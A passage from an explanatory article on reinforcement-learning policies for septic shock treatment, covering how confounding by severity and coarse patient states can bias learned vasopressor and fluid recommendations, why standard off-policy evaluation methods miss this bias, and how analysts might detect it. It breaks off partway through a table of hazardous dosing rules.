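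When norepinephrine alone isn't enough, doctors often add vasopressin, a hormone that constricts blood vessels through a different mechanism. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests adding it when the norepinephrine dose is climbing, but its recommendation doesn't name a threshold. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to look for the best time to start it. The researchers trained a model on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals, all already on norepinephrine. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the model chose whether to start vasopressin. They compared the model's recommendations with what doctors had done for 10,217 patients at 227 other American hospitals.

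| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA score at the start | 9 | 7 |

The one-hour gap understates the disagreement because the doctors' median covers only the patients who received the drug. For at least 5,698 patients, more than half the total, the rule advised vasopressin but the doctors never started it.

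Like the AI Clinician's vasopressor doses, this advice leans towards more treatment. Doctors tended to save vasopressin for sicker patients, so confounding by severity should have made it look harmful. The reward is one likely reason that it didn't. Besides survival, the model earned or lost points for changes in blood pressure, lactate, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose. Vasopressin raises blood pressure and allows doctors to reduce norepinephrine, which in turn can lower the SOFA score. The model could therefore collect points soon after starting the drug, whether or not the patient lived longer. (The recommendation isn't purely for more treatment, either, since vasopressin partly replaces norepinephrine.)

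Kalimouttou and colleagues found that the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' choices matched the rule, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The association was similar in the three outside databases, so it isn't limited to the Californian hospitals. It could still reflect unrecorded differences between patients whose treatment matched the rule and those whose treatment didn't.

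To gauge how large those differences would have to be, the researchers calculated an *E-value*. For a risk ratio $r$ above 1 (a protective ratio is first inverted), it is

$$E=r+\sqrt{r(r-1)}.$$

When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. For the study's odds ratio of 0.81, $r=1/\sqrt{0.81}\approx1.11$, which gives the E-value of 1.46. A hidden variable could account for the whole association if it made agreement with the rule 1.46 times as likely and was linked to a risk of death lower by the same factor. By the same formula, a factor of about 1.27 would be enough to make the confidence interval reach no effect.

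These thresholds are modest. The model had no data on the source of the infection or on how soon surgeons drained or removed it. In the observational studies that Prescott and colleagues pooled, early removal of the source was associated with 0.70 times the risk of death, so going without it was associated with 1.43 times the risk. This single omitted variable comes close to the required strength, although the association applies only to patients who need such a procedure and would bias the result only if those patients' doctors also agreed with the rule more often.

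One of the study's checks for confounding probably could not have detected even severe confounding. The researchers tested whether agreement with the rule was related to patients dying in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours, and found no clear link. But severity has no reason to affect whether a patient dies in an odd or even hour. The main result also lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward the same weight.

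Randomised trials suggest a smaller effect. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses the study as an example, cites a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04) with vasopressin-type drugs. It calls for caution because the learned rule's apparent benefit is larger than expected. Those trials mostly tested whether to use the drug rather than when to start it, so they don't refute the rule. In VASST, 35.4% of patients given added vasopressin died, compared with 39.3% of those given norepinephrine alone, a difference that could be due to chance. *Timing of vasoactive agents and corticosteroid initiation in septic shock* notes that the patients with less severe shock seemed to benefit, which would fit with starting vasopressin earlier.

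A trial under way in Utah and Idaho will directly test when to start vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* describes how hospitals alternate between starting it when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine and waiting until the dose reaches 0.4. The median doses at which the learned rule and doctors start vasopressin both lie between those thresholds. A good result for the lower threshold would support starting early, but it would not support the rule's choice of patients.

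### Why an average doesn't settle the dose for a subgroup

A trial's overall result is an average of the effects in different kinds of patient. If $P(g)$ is the share of patients in group $g$ and $\Delta(g)$ is the change in mortality that the treatment causes in that group, the average effect is

$$\Delta=\sum_g P(g)\,\Delta(g).$$

Suppose that restricting fluid lowers mortality by 2 percentage points in four fifths of patients and raises it by 8 points in the rest. The average effect is zero, but restricting fluid for everyone would badly harm that remaining fifth. This harm would be hard to detect in a trial of 1,500 people, because only about 150 patients in each arm would belong to the harmed group. If 40% of them died, the confidence interval for the difference would extend 11 points either way.

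The CLOVERS trial may contain a real case. *Fluid management for sepsis-induced hypotension in patients with advanced chronic kidney disease* reanalysed the 196 participants whose kidneys were failing before they got sepsis. Of those assigned to less fluid, 21.7% died, compared with 39.4% of those assigned to more. Subtracting these patients from the trial's totals shows that, among everyone else, 12.9% died with less fluid and 11.1% with more. The small advantage of less fluid in the whole trial came entirely from the kidney patients.

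Failing kidneys could plausibly make extra fluid dangerous, but the researchers did this analysis after the trial had ended. Testing 20 irrelevant subgroups will, on average, produce about one statistically significant result by chance. The 1.8-point difference among the other patients could also easily be due to chance. The finding is a good reason to study kidney patients separately, but it is weak evidence for giving everyone else more fluid.

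Some patients may also benefit from a higher blood pressure target than average. An earlier trial found no difference in mortality between targets of 65–70 and 80–85 mm Hg. But Prescott and colleagues report that among patients with long-standing high blood pressure, the higher target reduced the need for kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis, by 10.5 percentage points. Patients with the higher target also had more atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. A policy could match the best average dose of vasopressor and still give patients with long-standing high blood pressure too little to protect their kidneys.

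ARISE FLUIDS excluded patients who had already received more than 2 litres of fluid and those on restricted fluids for conditions such as heart failure. Both ARISE FLUIDS and CLOVERS covered only the first 24 hours of treatment, whereas the AI Clinician also recommends treatment on the second day after the onset of sepsis.

### Low pressure and rising lactate

Patients assigned to less fluid could still receive more if they deteriorated. In ARISE FLUIDS, doctors could give them 250 mL at a time if their blood pressure stayed low despite treatment, or if their lactate was above 4 mmol per litre or still rising after two hours. CLOVERS allowed "rescue fluids" for signs of severe fluid depletion. In CLASSIC, according to *Restrictive versus standard intravenous fluid therapy and NTproBNP in ICU patients*, doctors could give 250–500 mL for severely reduced blood flow to the organs. The trials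 therefore tested a low-fluid default with an exception for patients who deteriorated, and they don't support a policy that keeps fluid low for those patients too.

For a patient who has received 3 litres of fluid and now has a blood pressure of 75 mm Hg and a normal lactate, advice to give little or nothing more fits the trial evidence, and an unbiased algorithm might well give it. The same advice is much more suspect for a patient with a pressure of 55 whose lactate has risen from 3 to 5 in four hours. For such patients, as for those with very high SOFA scores, the records contain many deaths after treatment and few untreated patients for comparison. A mistake also does more harm. In the worked example, the low dose did not harm mild patients but raised the mortality of severe ones by 20 percentage points.

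Low pressure and rising lactate don't always call for more fluid. The patient may have fluid in the lungs or a failing heart, and the Surviving Sepsis Campaign advises against continuing fluids just because lactate hasn't returned to normal. The usual alternative then is a vasopressor. For patients in unstable shock, the campaign says that starting fluids and vasopressors together may be warranted, and ARISE FLUIDS allowed this in both groups when blood pressure was critically low. Advice to withhold fluid from the second patient and raise the norepinephrine dose would resemble the early-vasopressor group's care. Advice to give neither would need some other justification, such as a decision by the patient or family to limit treatment.

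## Why can standard offline evaluation miss the bias?

Researchers can't run a trial of every policy that an algorithm produces, so they first use old records to estimate how patients would have fared under it. This is called *off-policy evaluation*. Sepsis researchers have relied on three checks: calculating the policy's value from the learned model, reweighting the recorded patients, and plotting mortality against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose given. A policy that under-treats patients can pass all three, because they all assume that patients in the same state are interchangeable. That assumption is doubtful in intensive care. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that the sickest patients there receive different treatments for reasons that the records only partly capture.

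### Values calculated from the model

The simplest check follows the new policy through the same transition table that produced it and averages the rewards, so the table's bias also affects the score. In the worked example, where one state mixes 800 mild and 200 severe patients, this check estimates a mortality of 6.5% if everyone gets the low dose, but the true figure is 16%.

Testing on held-out patients doesn't reveal the bias, because the same doctors chose those patients' doses. Such a test can expose a model that has fitted chance patterns, but this pattern comes from how the doctors chose doses, so it appears in the held-out data too.

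Chance patterns inflate model-based values as well. In their 2018 experiments, Gottesman and colleagues sorted MIMIC-III patients into 750 states, learned a policy from a random 80% of the patients and tested it on the rest. They repeated this 50 times. The model-based estimate of the policy's value was about 70 on a scale from −100 to 100. With their discount factor of 0.95 and an average stay of 13 windows, a policy under which nobody died would be worth only about 51. To reach 70, every patient would have to survive and leave after about seven windows, but 21% of the patients died.

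Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, in *ICU-Sepsis*, found similar optimism when they turned the AI Clinician's design into a benchmark, a fixed simulated task on which researchers can compare algorithms. When they allowed every dose that occurred more than five times in a state, the best policy had a predicted survival of 96%, compared with 77% among the real patients. Raising the threshold to 20 lowered the prediction to 88%. They suspect that the first policy exploited rare doses that happened to go well, which would be another case of the winner's curse.

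*Fitted Q evaluation* replaces the table with a regression model, often a neural network, that analysts train on the records to predict outcomes under the new policy. Its estimates are usually more realistic than the values an algorithm calculates while learning. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, compared the two in a Korean stroke registry and found that the algorithm's own values overstated the policy's advantage by a factor of 5 to 131.

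But fitted Q evaluation can mistake severity for a treatment effect. Rhee used it to compare a learned policy for anti-clotting drugs with doctors' choices for 44,894 patients. The learned policy seemed slightly better, and the evidence looked strong (p = 0.0002) when the reward included a penalty for early deterioration. The E-value was about 18, so only an extremely strong hidden confounder could explain the result. Rhee then adjusted the reward by subtracting the outcome predicted from each patient's condition on arrival. The advantage shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant.

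A patient's condition on arrival does not depend on which policy is followed afterwards, so subtracting a prediction based on that condition should not change the true difference between two policies. The drop suggests that the regression had attributed differences between patients to the policy, although chance could account for some of it. In Rhee's study, the distortion came through the reward rather than pooled states, and the E-value did not reveal it.

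### Reweighting the recorded patients

*Importance sampling* uses patients' actual outcomes instead of a model's predictions. If doctors gave a dose to a quarter of the patients in a state and the new policy would give it to all of them, each patient who received it counts four times. For $N$ patients, the estimated value of the new policy is

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_n R_n,\qquad w_n=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{n,t}\mid s_{n,t})}{\pi_b(a_{n,t}\mid s_{n,t})}.$$

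Here $R_n$ is the total reward for patient $n$. The weight $w_n$ is a product of ratios, one for each window. Each ratio is the probability that the new policy gives the recorded dose in that state, divided by the probability that the doctors gave it.

The formula gives the correct value if there are enough records and $\pi_b$ is correct. Analysts usually estimate $\pi_b$ as the share of patients in the state who received the dose. If doctors chose doses by severity and the state doesn't include severity, that share is the wrong probability for nearly every patient.

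In the worked example, the new policy gives everyone the low dose, so patients who received the high dose have a weight of zero. The low-dose patients have these weights:

| | Patients on low dose | Deaths | Doctors' true rate of giving it | Correct weight | Weight from the pooled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 720 | 36 | 90% | 1.11 | 1.35 |
| Severe | 20 | 12 | 10% | 10 | 1.35 |

The pooled state gives every low-dose patient the same weight, 1/0.74 or about 1.35, because 74% of all patients in the state got that dose. The 48 deaths among them then count as 65 per thousand patients, for an estimated mortality of 6.5%. The correct weights count each severe patient on the low dose as ten patients. With these weights, the 36 deaths among mild patients count as 40 and the 12 among severe patients count as 120, which gives the true mortality of 16%.

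This wrong answer is identical to the one from the transition table because, with one state and one decision, the two methods are the same calculation. The match is therefore not confirmation. *Doubly robust* estimators, which use outcomes to correct a model's predictions, also fail here. They are accurate if either the model or the treatment probabilities are right, but in the worked example both are wrong in the same way, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 6.5%. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, standard estimators cannot separate a treatment's effect from the influence of an unrecorded factor.

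The error grows when survivors face a second decision in the same state. Low doses in both windows would kill 24.6% of patients, but importance sampling with pooled probabilities estimates between 10% and 12%, depending on the version of the formula. Under the doctors' practice, fewer than one severe patient in the original thousand survives a low dose and then receives another, so the records contain almost no evidence of what this policy does to the severely ill.

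### How many patients count?

When a policy recommends one dose per state, a patient's weight drops to zero the first time the doctor chooses a different one. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients in Gottesman's experiments had received the recommended dose in every window. Their stays were unusually short, averaging 3.7 windows instead of 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common dose matched only 167 patients.

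Gottesman's team used the number of matching patients as the *effective sample size*. A more general formula also allows for unequal weights:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

The result equals the number of patients when all weights are equal and falls towards 1 when a single patient has nearly all the weight. With so few effective patients, the basic estimators in the 2018 experiments produced values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. Analysts therefore often divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$. This *weighted* importance sampling introduces some bias but makes the estimates much more stable.

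Newer policies have the same problem. Pei and colleagues tested a language-model policy on 500 patients, and the effective sample size was 1.9. It was only 2.5 for a simpler model they trained only to imitate doctors, because small departures from the estimated treatment probabilities multiply over a whole stay.

Pei's team also scored a policy of random doses. Values can only range from −1 to 1, but a doubly robust estimator gave this policy −1.50, while fitted Q evaluation gave it +0.40. Both methods valued the language-model policy above the doctors', and the researchers consider such agreement more informative than either result alone. Agreement guards against some errors, but the doubly robust estimator uses the predictions from fitted Q evaluation, and both methods depend on the same 20 recorded variables, so both would miss the same unrecorded severity.

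Evaluation can use far more of the data when the policy is more cautious. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* describes a policy that makes recommendations only when similar patients had received several reasonable treatments. The policy's effective sample sizes were between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice.

A large effective sample size makes an estimate more precise, but the estimate can still be confounded. In the worked example, evaluating the low dose with the pooled weights gives an effective sample size of 740. The correct weights give 346, because the 20 severe patients on the low dose have to represent all 200 severe patients. The biased estimate therefore looks more reliable than the accurate one.

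### Why did giving no treatment score so well?

Gottesman's team compared four policies: the learned one, the doctors' own, one that picked doses at random and one that never gave fluids or vasopressors. The learned policy had an advantage under a weighted doubly robust estimator. Under a weighted estimator that didn't use a model, that advantage disappeared and the zero-treatment policy seemed best. Only patients who had received neither treatment had any weight under the zero-treatment policy, and they were at lower risk from the start.

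The zero-treatment policy also outscored the doctors in most of the AI Clinician's 500 candidate models. Jeter and colleagues wrote that this result "does not pass the smell test". They argued that the model was skewed towards healthier patients, who made up nearly two thirds of the population, and that importance sampling gives almost no weight to cases where the policy differs from the doctors. If a policy disagreed with the doctors about the hardest cases, bad outcomes in those cases could therefore have little effect on its score.

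Komorowski and colleagues replied that the critics had overlooked how the estimator scores the zero-treatment policy. It discards every patient who received a drug, which leaves only the healthiest, so the score can't be compared with those of the doctors or the AI policy. Komorowski's team argued that the AI policy didn't benefit in the same way, since its doses were very different from zero treatment.

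Their explanation of the zero-treatment score is convincing and doesn't require a broken model. But it means the estimator can rank a dangerous policy above the doctors' policy, and the AI Clinician's own score came from the same estimator. The difference in doses doesn't show that the patients used to compute that score were typical.

A hypothetical hospital has 900 stable patients, of whom 5% die, and 100 critical patients, of whom half die even though doctors treat them all. Overall mortality is 9.5%. A new policy copies the doctors for the stable patients but withholds treatment from the critical ones. None of the critical patients' records match the new policy, so they get zero weight, and weighted importance sampling estimates the policy's mortality at 5%. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* warns that a policy that never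 treats critical patients would remove most of the deaths from the calculation and receive a misleadingly high value.

In that hospital, the states perfectly separate stable patients from critical ones, so the false score comes from a lack of overlap, not from pooling. But the two problems can reinforce each other when pooling leads an algorithm to withhold treatment from very sick patients and weighted importance sampling then leaves those patients out of the score.

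If the model was at fault, as Jeter's team suspected, the AI Clinician's doses are also suspect because they came from that model. If only the scoring was at fault, the doses might be sound, but the evidence that they would save lives is weak. To strengthen that evidence, the designers would have to show that the patients who determined the AI policy's score were about as sick as the rest. In their reply, they instead point to how much the policies' doses differed. The short stays in Gottesman's experiments suggest that unrepresentative patients are not limited to the zero-treatment policy, although a short stay can end in early death as well as quick recovery.

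The AI Clinician was also chosen for having the highest score among 500 candidates. If all the candidates had been equally good and chance had varied their scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would have been about 15 points too high, equivalent to 7.5 percentage points of mortality. The designers' test on a second database avoids this problem if its patients' data weren't used to make the choice. But the test doesn't remove confounding by severity, because doctors in other hospitals also tend to give sicker patients more treatment.

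### Mortality and distance from the recommended dose

Some researchers skip the weights and plot mortality against the difference between the dose each patient received and the dose the algorithm recommended. The plot is often U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the doctor and the algorithm agreed. This pattern does not by itself show that following the algorithm saves lives.

Gottesman's team drew this plot for their learned policy and got the expected U-shaped curve. They also got U-shaped curves for the random policy and the zero-treatment policy. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

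When the policy recommends zero treatment, the difference between the recommended dose and the dose given is just the dose given. The plot shows that patients on larger doses died more often, as they would if doctors gave more to sicker patients. In the worked example, 6.5% of patients died when the doctor gave the recommended low dose and 29.2% died when the doctor did not, even though the high dose was better.

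The other policies give similar curves because of how researchers divide the doses. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so when each level holds an equal share of the records, all but the highest level lie close to zero. On the AI Clinician's scale, for example, the middle three levels might correspond to recommendations of about 30, 100 and 300 mL of fluid. For a patient who received 2,000 mL in one window, the gap between the dose given and the dose recommended would be 1,970, 1,900 or 1,700 mL. The patient's place on the plot therefore depends almost entirely on what the doctor gave, and only a recommendation at the top level would move it much.

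Equal-width dose levels would reduce this effect, but nearly all the records would then fall into the lowest few levels, leaving very few for the sickest patients. Gottesman and colleagues recommend avoiding such plots.

### When random doses score as well as doctors

In the *ICU-Sepsis* benchmark, a policy's score is the share of simulated patients who survive. Anyone can calculate it exactly, because the benchmark's transition table defines the whole simulated world. Choudhary and colleagues report a score of 0.78 both for the doctors' policy and for choosing at random among the 25 doses.

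Choudhary's team attributes the strong performance of random doses to how the benchmark handles rare doses, so the result doesn't mean that dosing is irrelevant in real patients. Only 2,238 of the benchmark's 17,825 combinations of state and dose occurred more than 20 times in the records, or about three of the 25 doses per state. The designers had to invent what happens after the others. By default, a rare dose has the average effect of the common doses in that state, so picking at random among all 25 doses is equivalent to picking at random among the few that doctors often used.

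*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) compared the default rule with another supplied with the benchmark, under which any rare dose leads to death.

| Policy | Score if rare doses act like the average common dose | Score if rare doses lead to death | Chance of using at least one rare dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random doses | 0.780 | 0.008 | 98.9% |
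| Doctors | 0.782 | 0.416 | 47.6% |
| Best policy using only common doses | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0% |

The second rule is deliberately extreme. About 77% of the real patients survived, so the doctors' rare doses clearly weren't all fatal. Alif and colleagues use the two rules to bound a policy's score. The death rule gives the lowest possible score, and the averaging rule gives the highest if rare doses are no better than common ones. Without that condition, the random policy could score as high as 0.997. Of the comparisons where at least one policy uses rare doses, only 6.6% have the same winner however the gaps are filled.

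The averaging rule explains why random doses aren't disastrous in the benchmark, but it doesn't fully explain why choosing at random among the common doses works as well as the doctors' own choices. Pooling could contribute to that. If the worked example had a second state with 200 mild and 800 severe patients, and the same death rates and prescribing habits, mortality in that state would be 21.9% after the low dose and 39.1% after the high dose.

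| | Doctors | Random, according to the table | Random, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly mild state | 12.4% | 17.9% | 14.0% |
| Mostly severe state | 34.6% | 30.5% | 41.0% |
| Both states | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.5% |

Random doses look worse than they are in the first state and better in the second. Across both states, they almost tie with the doctors' doses, although they would actually kill 4 more patients per hundred. Neither dose is rare, so the averaging rule doesn't affect this result. Random doses could also almost tie with the doctors' if the common doses really had similar effects. We can't tell from the benchmark's scores how much each of these causes contributes.

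To measure such errors, Alif's team used a sepsis simulator, where the true probabilities are known. The simulator came from *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019), which includes an example of a learned policy that off-policy evaluation rated too highly. Alif's team generated hospital records from the simulator and built benchmarks from them as *ICU-Sepsis* did. They declared one policy the winner only when its lowest possible score beat the other's highest. None of the 152,237 declared winners was wrong when they used the simulator's true probabilities for the common doses, but 10.6% were wrong when they estimated those probabilities from the simulated records.

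They then merged states by hiding patient information that the simulated doctors had used. In a comparable benchmark with the full states, 7.5% of declared winners were wrong. This rose to 43.7% when diabetes was hidden, but only to 9.8% when both diabetes and glucose were hidden.

These percentages count only wrong rankings, so a lower percentage when more information is hidden doesn't mean less harm. With diabetes hidden, one standard learned policy had a true value of 0.40 on the simulator's scale from −1 to 1, while the doctors' policy, estimated from the same merged states, had a value of 0.32. With glucose hidden as well, most of the rankings were right, but the learned policy's true value fell to −0.01, below the 0.09 of the estimated doctors' policy.

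Alif and colleagues conclude that no way of filling in rare doses can limit the error from merged states, because that error is already in the probabilities for the common doses. *ICU-Sepsis* also uses merged states (713, formed by k-means), but it has no known ground truth, so no one can measure the resulting error.

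## How can the bias be detected before a policy is used?

Analysts can look for signs of pooling in the records and the recommended doses without knowing how patients would fare under the new policy. A zero-treatment policy that scores as well as the doctors is an early warning, but it doesn't show which states cause the bias. The easiest way to find those states is to check how ill the patients in each one were, because this needs no new model.

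### Compare severity within each state

For each state, the analyst compares how ill the high-dose and low-dose patients were just before they received the dose. In the worked example, 69% of the high-dose patients were severely ill, compared with 3% of the low-dose patients. If doctors had ignored severity when choosing the dose, both figures would be close to 20%, the share of severe patients in the whole state.

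Such a gap matters only if it changes the recorded death rates. If $m(u,a)$ is the mortality of patients with severity $u$ on dose $a$, the error in the recorded mortality for that dose is

$$B(s,a)=\sum_u\bigl[P(u\mid s,a)-P(u\mid s)\bigr]\,m(u,a).$$

In the worked example, recorded mortality is 17.2 points too high for the high dose and 9.5 points too low for the low dose. Together, these errors turn a 4-point benefit into an apparent harm of 22.7 points. Analysts can use this formula to rank states by the size of the error, although the estimates will be rough where few severe patients received the low dose.

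*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* includes a version of this test that starts from the doses. The Johns Hopkins researchers reasoned that if doctors treat two recognisable groups in a state differently, the doctors are using information that the state lacks. In the 15 states where septic shock was most common, they compared the vasopressor doses of patients in shock with those of the other patients. The gap was smaller in states built with their remedy. However, the shock label is a poor choice for this test because the definition of septic shock includes vasopressor treatment.

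Lactate is a better choice if the analyst uses the last value from before the dose. A later value may have fallen because the treatment worked, which would make the treated patients look healthier than they were. Variables that the designers left out of the states, such as an index of the patient's other illnesses, are also worth testing.

Testing 750 states at the usual 5% significance threshold would flag about 38 by chance alone. The test also can't detect differences in severity that nobody recorded. Two dose groups with identical lactate could still differ in how ill the patients looked to the doctor.

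### Split the suspect states and relearn

The next step is to divide each suspect state by severity, relearn the policy, and check whether the recommended dose rises for the sicker patients. The analyst should relearn the whole table of values, because new values in one state change the values of the states that lead to it.

Splitting patients into a sicker half and a healthier half can miss the bias. In the worked example, the sicker half would contain all 200 severe patients and 300 mild ones. Recorded mortality in that half would be 8.8% on the low dose and 35% on the high dose, so the algorithm would still recommend the low dose. Separating exactly the sickest fifth would reverse the recommendation, but adding just 13 mild patients to that group would hide the benefit of the high dose again. Only 20 severe patients received the low dose, so a few mild patients on the same dose greatly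 lower its recorded mortality.

Analysts should try several cut-off points for splitting a state into sicker and healthier patients, and even then an unchanged dose doesn't prove that the state is sound. A dose may also change by chance, because the smaller states have fewer records for each dose. To allow for this, analysts can split the same states at random many times and check whether the dose for the sicker patients rises more after the real split than after the random ones.

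If it does, confounding by severity may have distorted the original estimates, or those estimates may have been right for the group as a whole while the sicker patients needed more treatment than the average patient. To distinguish these, the analyst can average each dose's death rates across the new, smaller states, weighting each state by its share of the original state, and compare the results with the pooled table. If doctors had assigned the doses at random, the two sets of figures would match apart from chance. In the worked example, the order of the doses in one set is the reverse of the order in the other.

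### Plot the recommended dose against severity

A policy can recommend a reasonable average dose and still give too little to the sickest patients. Plotting the policy's doses and the doctors' doses against severity would show this. A warning sign is that the doctors' doses keep rising with severity while the policy's level off or fall. Lactate is again a better measure of severity than the full SOFA score, because the SOFA score rises with the vasopressor dose.

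The Johns Hopkins researchers made a coarse version of this comparison by sorting patients into no sepsis, sepsis and septic shock. Their policy recommended the highest vasopressor doses less often than doctors gave them. For patients without sepsis, doctors preferred little or no fluid, while the policy often chose intermediate volumes. The policy did recommend high fluid volumes in shock, but in these two respects it matched treatment to severity less closely than doctors did.

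Any policy that assigns one dose per state will flatten the curve somewhat, because the sickest and healthiest patients in a state get the same dose. A fairer comparison would replace each doctor's dose with the average dose doctors gave in that patient's state. If the policy's curve is still lower among the sickest patients, the coarse states alone don't explain the gap. The plot can't show whether the doctors' doses were right.

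### Hide a variable in a simulator

In a simulator, researchers know how every treatment affects every patient, so they can hide a sign of severity and measure how much worse the learned policy becomes. The sepsis simulator from Oberst and Sontag has four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose) and three treatments, each either on or off (antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation). A patient dies if at least three vital signs are abnormal at once, and leaves hospital when all four are normal and all treatments have stopped.

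Oberst and Sontag simulated the treatment of 1,000 patients by doctors who knew everything about them and chose the best action 95% of the time and a random one otherwise. They then hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status and learned a policy from the remaining data. Two standard evaluation methods rated this policy above the doctors', but it was worse. For one patient, it would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low.

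The cause resembles confounding by severity. The learned model grouped patients with normal and abnormal glucose together if their other three signs were normal. The simulated doctors could see glucose, so they would tend to stop treatment when it was also normal, and those patients went home. Stopping treatment therefore looked safe for everyone in the pooled state. But the simulator exaggerates the effect, because its patients cannot leave hospital until treatment stops.

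Oberst and Sontag also showed how an analyst without access to the simulator might find such a fault. Their method replays each patient's course under the new policy while keeping the patient's "luck" the same. It assumes that the next state is the state $j$ with the largest value of

$$\log P(j\mid s,a)+g_j,$$

where $g_j$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution. The method draws noise values that fit what really happened, then changes the treatment and recalculates the course. In about 10% of the courses, the patient had died but the model predicted survival under the new policy. A doctor could review those patients' full notes, much as in trajectory inspection. The data can't confirm the assumption about the noise, because other models of chance fit the same records equally well.

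To isolate the effect of confounding, researchers could use the simulator to train one policy on full states, a second on pooled states with randomly assigned treatments, and a third on pooled states with treatments chosen by doctors who see the hidden variable. Any drop in treatment from the first policy to the second comes from having to treat different patients alike. Any further drop in the third comes from the doctors' choices. In the worked example, the first two policies would give severe patients the high dose, and the third would give them the low dose.

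*Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) uses a design close to the second of these policies. It computes policies from a mixture of the transition tables for diabetic and non-diabetic patients, then tests them on patients whose transitions follow their own group's table. If the mixture is weighted only by group size, the doctors' choices don't affect it.

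Treatments in the simulator are either on or off, so the "dose" is the share of time a policy treats patients of a given severity. The result also depends on which variable the researchers hide. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) used the same simulator but linked the hidden factor to better outcomes. Standard evaluation then overrated giving antibiotics at the start and underrated withholding them. A test for under-treatment must hide a variable that both worsens the patient's outlook and leads doctors to treat more. Even then, a simulator can show only that a method is vulnerable, not that a particular hospital's policy is biased.

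Analysts can try something similar on real records by removing lactate, relearning the policy and measuring how far the dose falls for patients with high lactate. The fall suggests how the absence of an unrecorded sign might affect the policy. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* applies the same reasoning in the sepsis simulator by hiding each vital sign in turn and measuring how much the odds of each transition change. The largest change indicated the influence of diabetes well for diabetic patients but overstated it for the others.

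### Raise the lactate and watch the dose

In a plot of real patients, those with different lactate levels also differ in other ways. Ren and Liao avoided this problem by varying only the recorded lactate, as part of what they call a counterfactual clinical audit. They set lactate to the same value throughout each patient's recent record, up to 24 hours, and repeated this at 15 levels, from two standard deviations below the average to five above. At each level, they averaged the recommended treatment over all test patients.

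They then calculated the rank correlation between lactate and treatment, which is +1 if treatment rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step. It was −0.67 for the model that imitates doctors and +1.00 for the model that estimates action values without seeing past doses. Yet the imitating model did better on both standard measures:

| | Imitating model | Action-value model |
|---|---|---|
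| Rank correlation of treatment with lactate | −0.67 | +1.00 |
| Average squared error in predicting doctors' doses | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
| Value from fitted Q evaluation | 65.3 | 63.4 |

Ren and Liao attribute this to the withdrawal of care from dying patients. Lactate often climbs as a patient's condition becomes hopeless, so the records contain very high lactate followed by a falling vasopressor dose, with no label showing that care was withdrawn. The imitating model applies that pattern to patients whom doctors are still trying to save. Learning the pattern lowers the model's squared error, which measures only how closely the model matches the doctors.

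This explanation is plausible, but Ren and Liao say they prepared their data the same way as the AI Clinician's designers, who excluded patients who died within 24 hours of stopping vasopressors. If Ren and Liao kept that exclusion, it had already removed the clearest cases of withdrawal. Repeating the audit with looser and stricter exclusions would test the explanation directly.

Both models use continuous measurements, so the audit doesn't show that pooled states caused the falling dose. Analysts could still use it on a table of states. If a patient's lactate rises from 2 to 6 but the patient stays in the same state, the recommended dose can't change. The share of patients for whom this happens would measure how much information about lactate the states have lost.

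The rank correlation also does not measure the size of the dose. Halving every dose that the second model recommended would leave its score at +1.00. The audit can therefore detect a policy that responds to severity in the wrong direction, but not one that responds in the right direction and always gives too little. The lactate results come from one training run of each model, on MIMIC-III alone.

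Changing lactate alone can also create implausible patients. Another of Ren and Liao's audits reduces this problem by lowering blood pressure while raising heart rate and lactate, as happens when shock worsens. On MIMIC-III, the action-value model raised the vasopressor dose more steeply for this combined deterioration than for low blood pressure alone, while the imitating model responded almost identically to both.

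Ren and Liao's audit uses the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guidelines to decide which responses are correct. This works best where the guidance is firm, as it is for treating dangerously low blood pressure. The guidelines also recommend using lactate to guide resuscitation, but lactate can be high for reasons other than shock, and the audit combines fluid and vasopressor in one figure. A policy that improved on the guidelines could fail the audit. Ren and Liao regard the audit as a minimum safety screen and say that a policy that passes still needs testing in patients.

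### Check for obviously dangerous doses

Some recommendations are so extreme that analysts can check for them with simple rules. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four hazards, developed with clinical experts, and reports how often doctors and the AI Clinician chose the hazardous action in MIMIC-III.

| Patient's condition | Hazardous action | How often doctors chose it |
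|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 53.7% of 29,089 cases |
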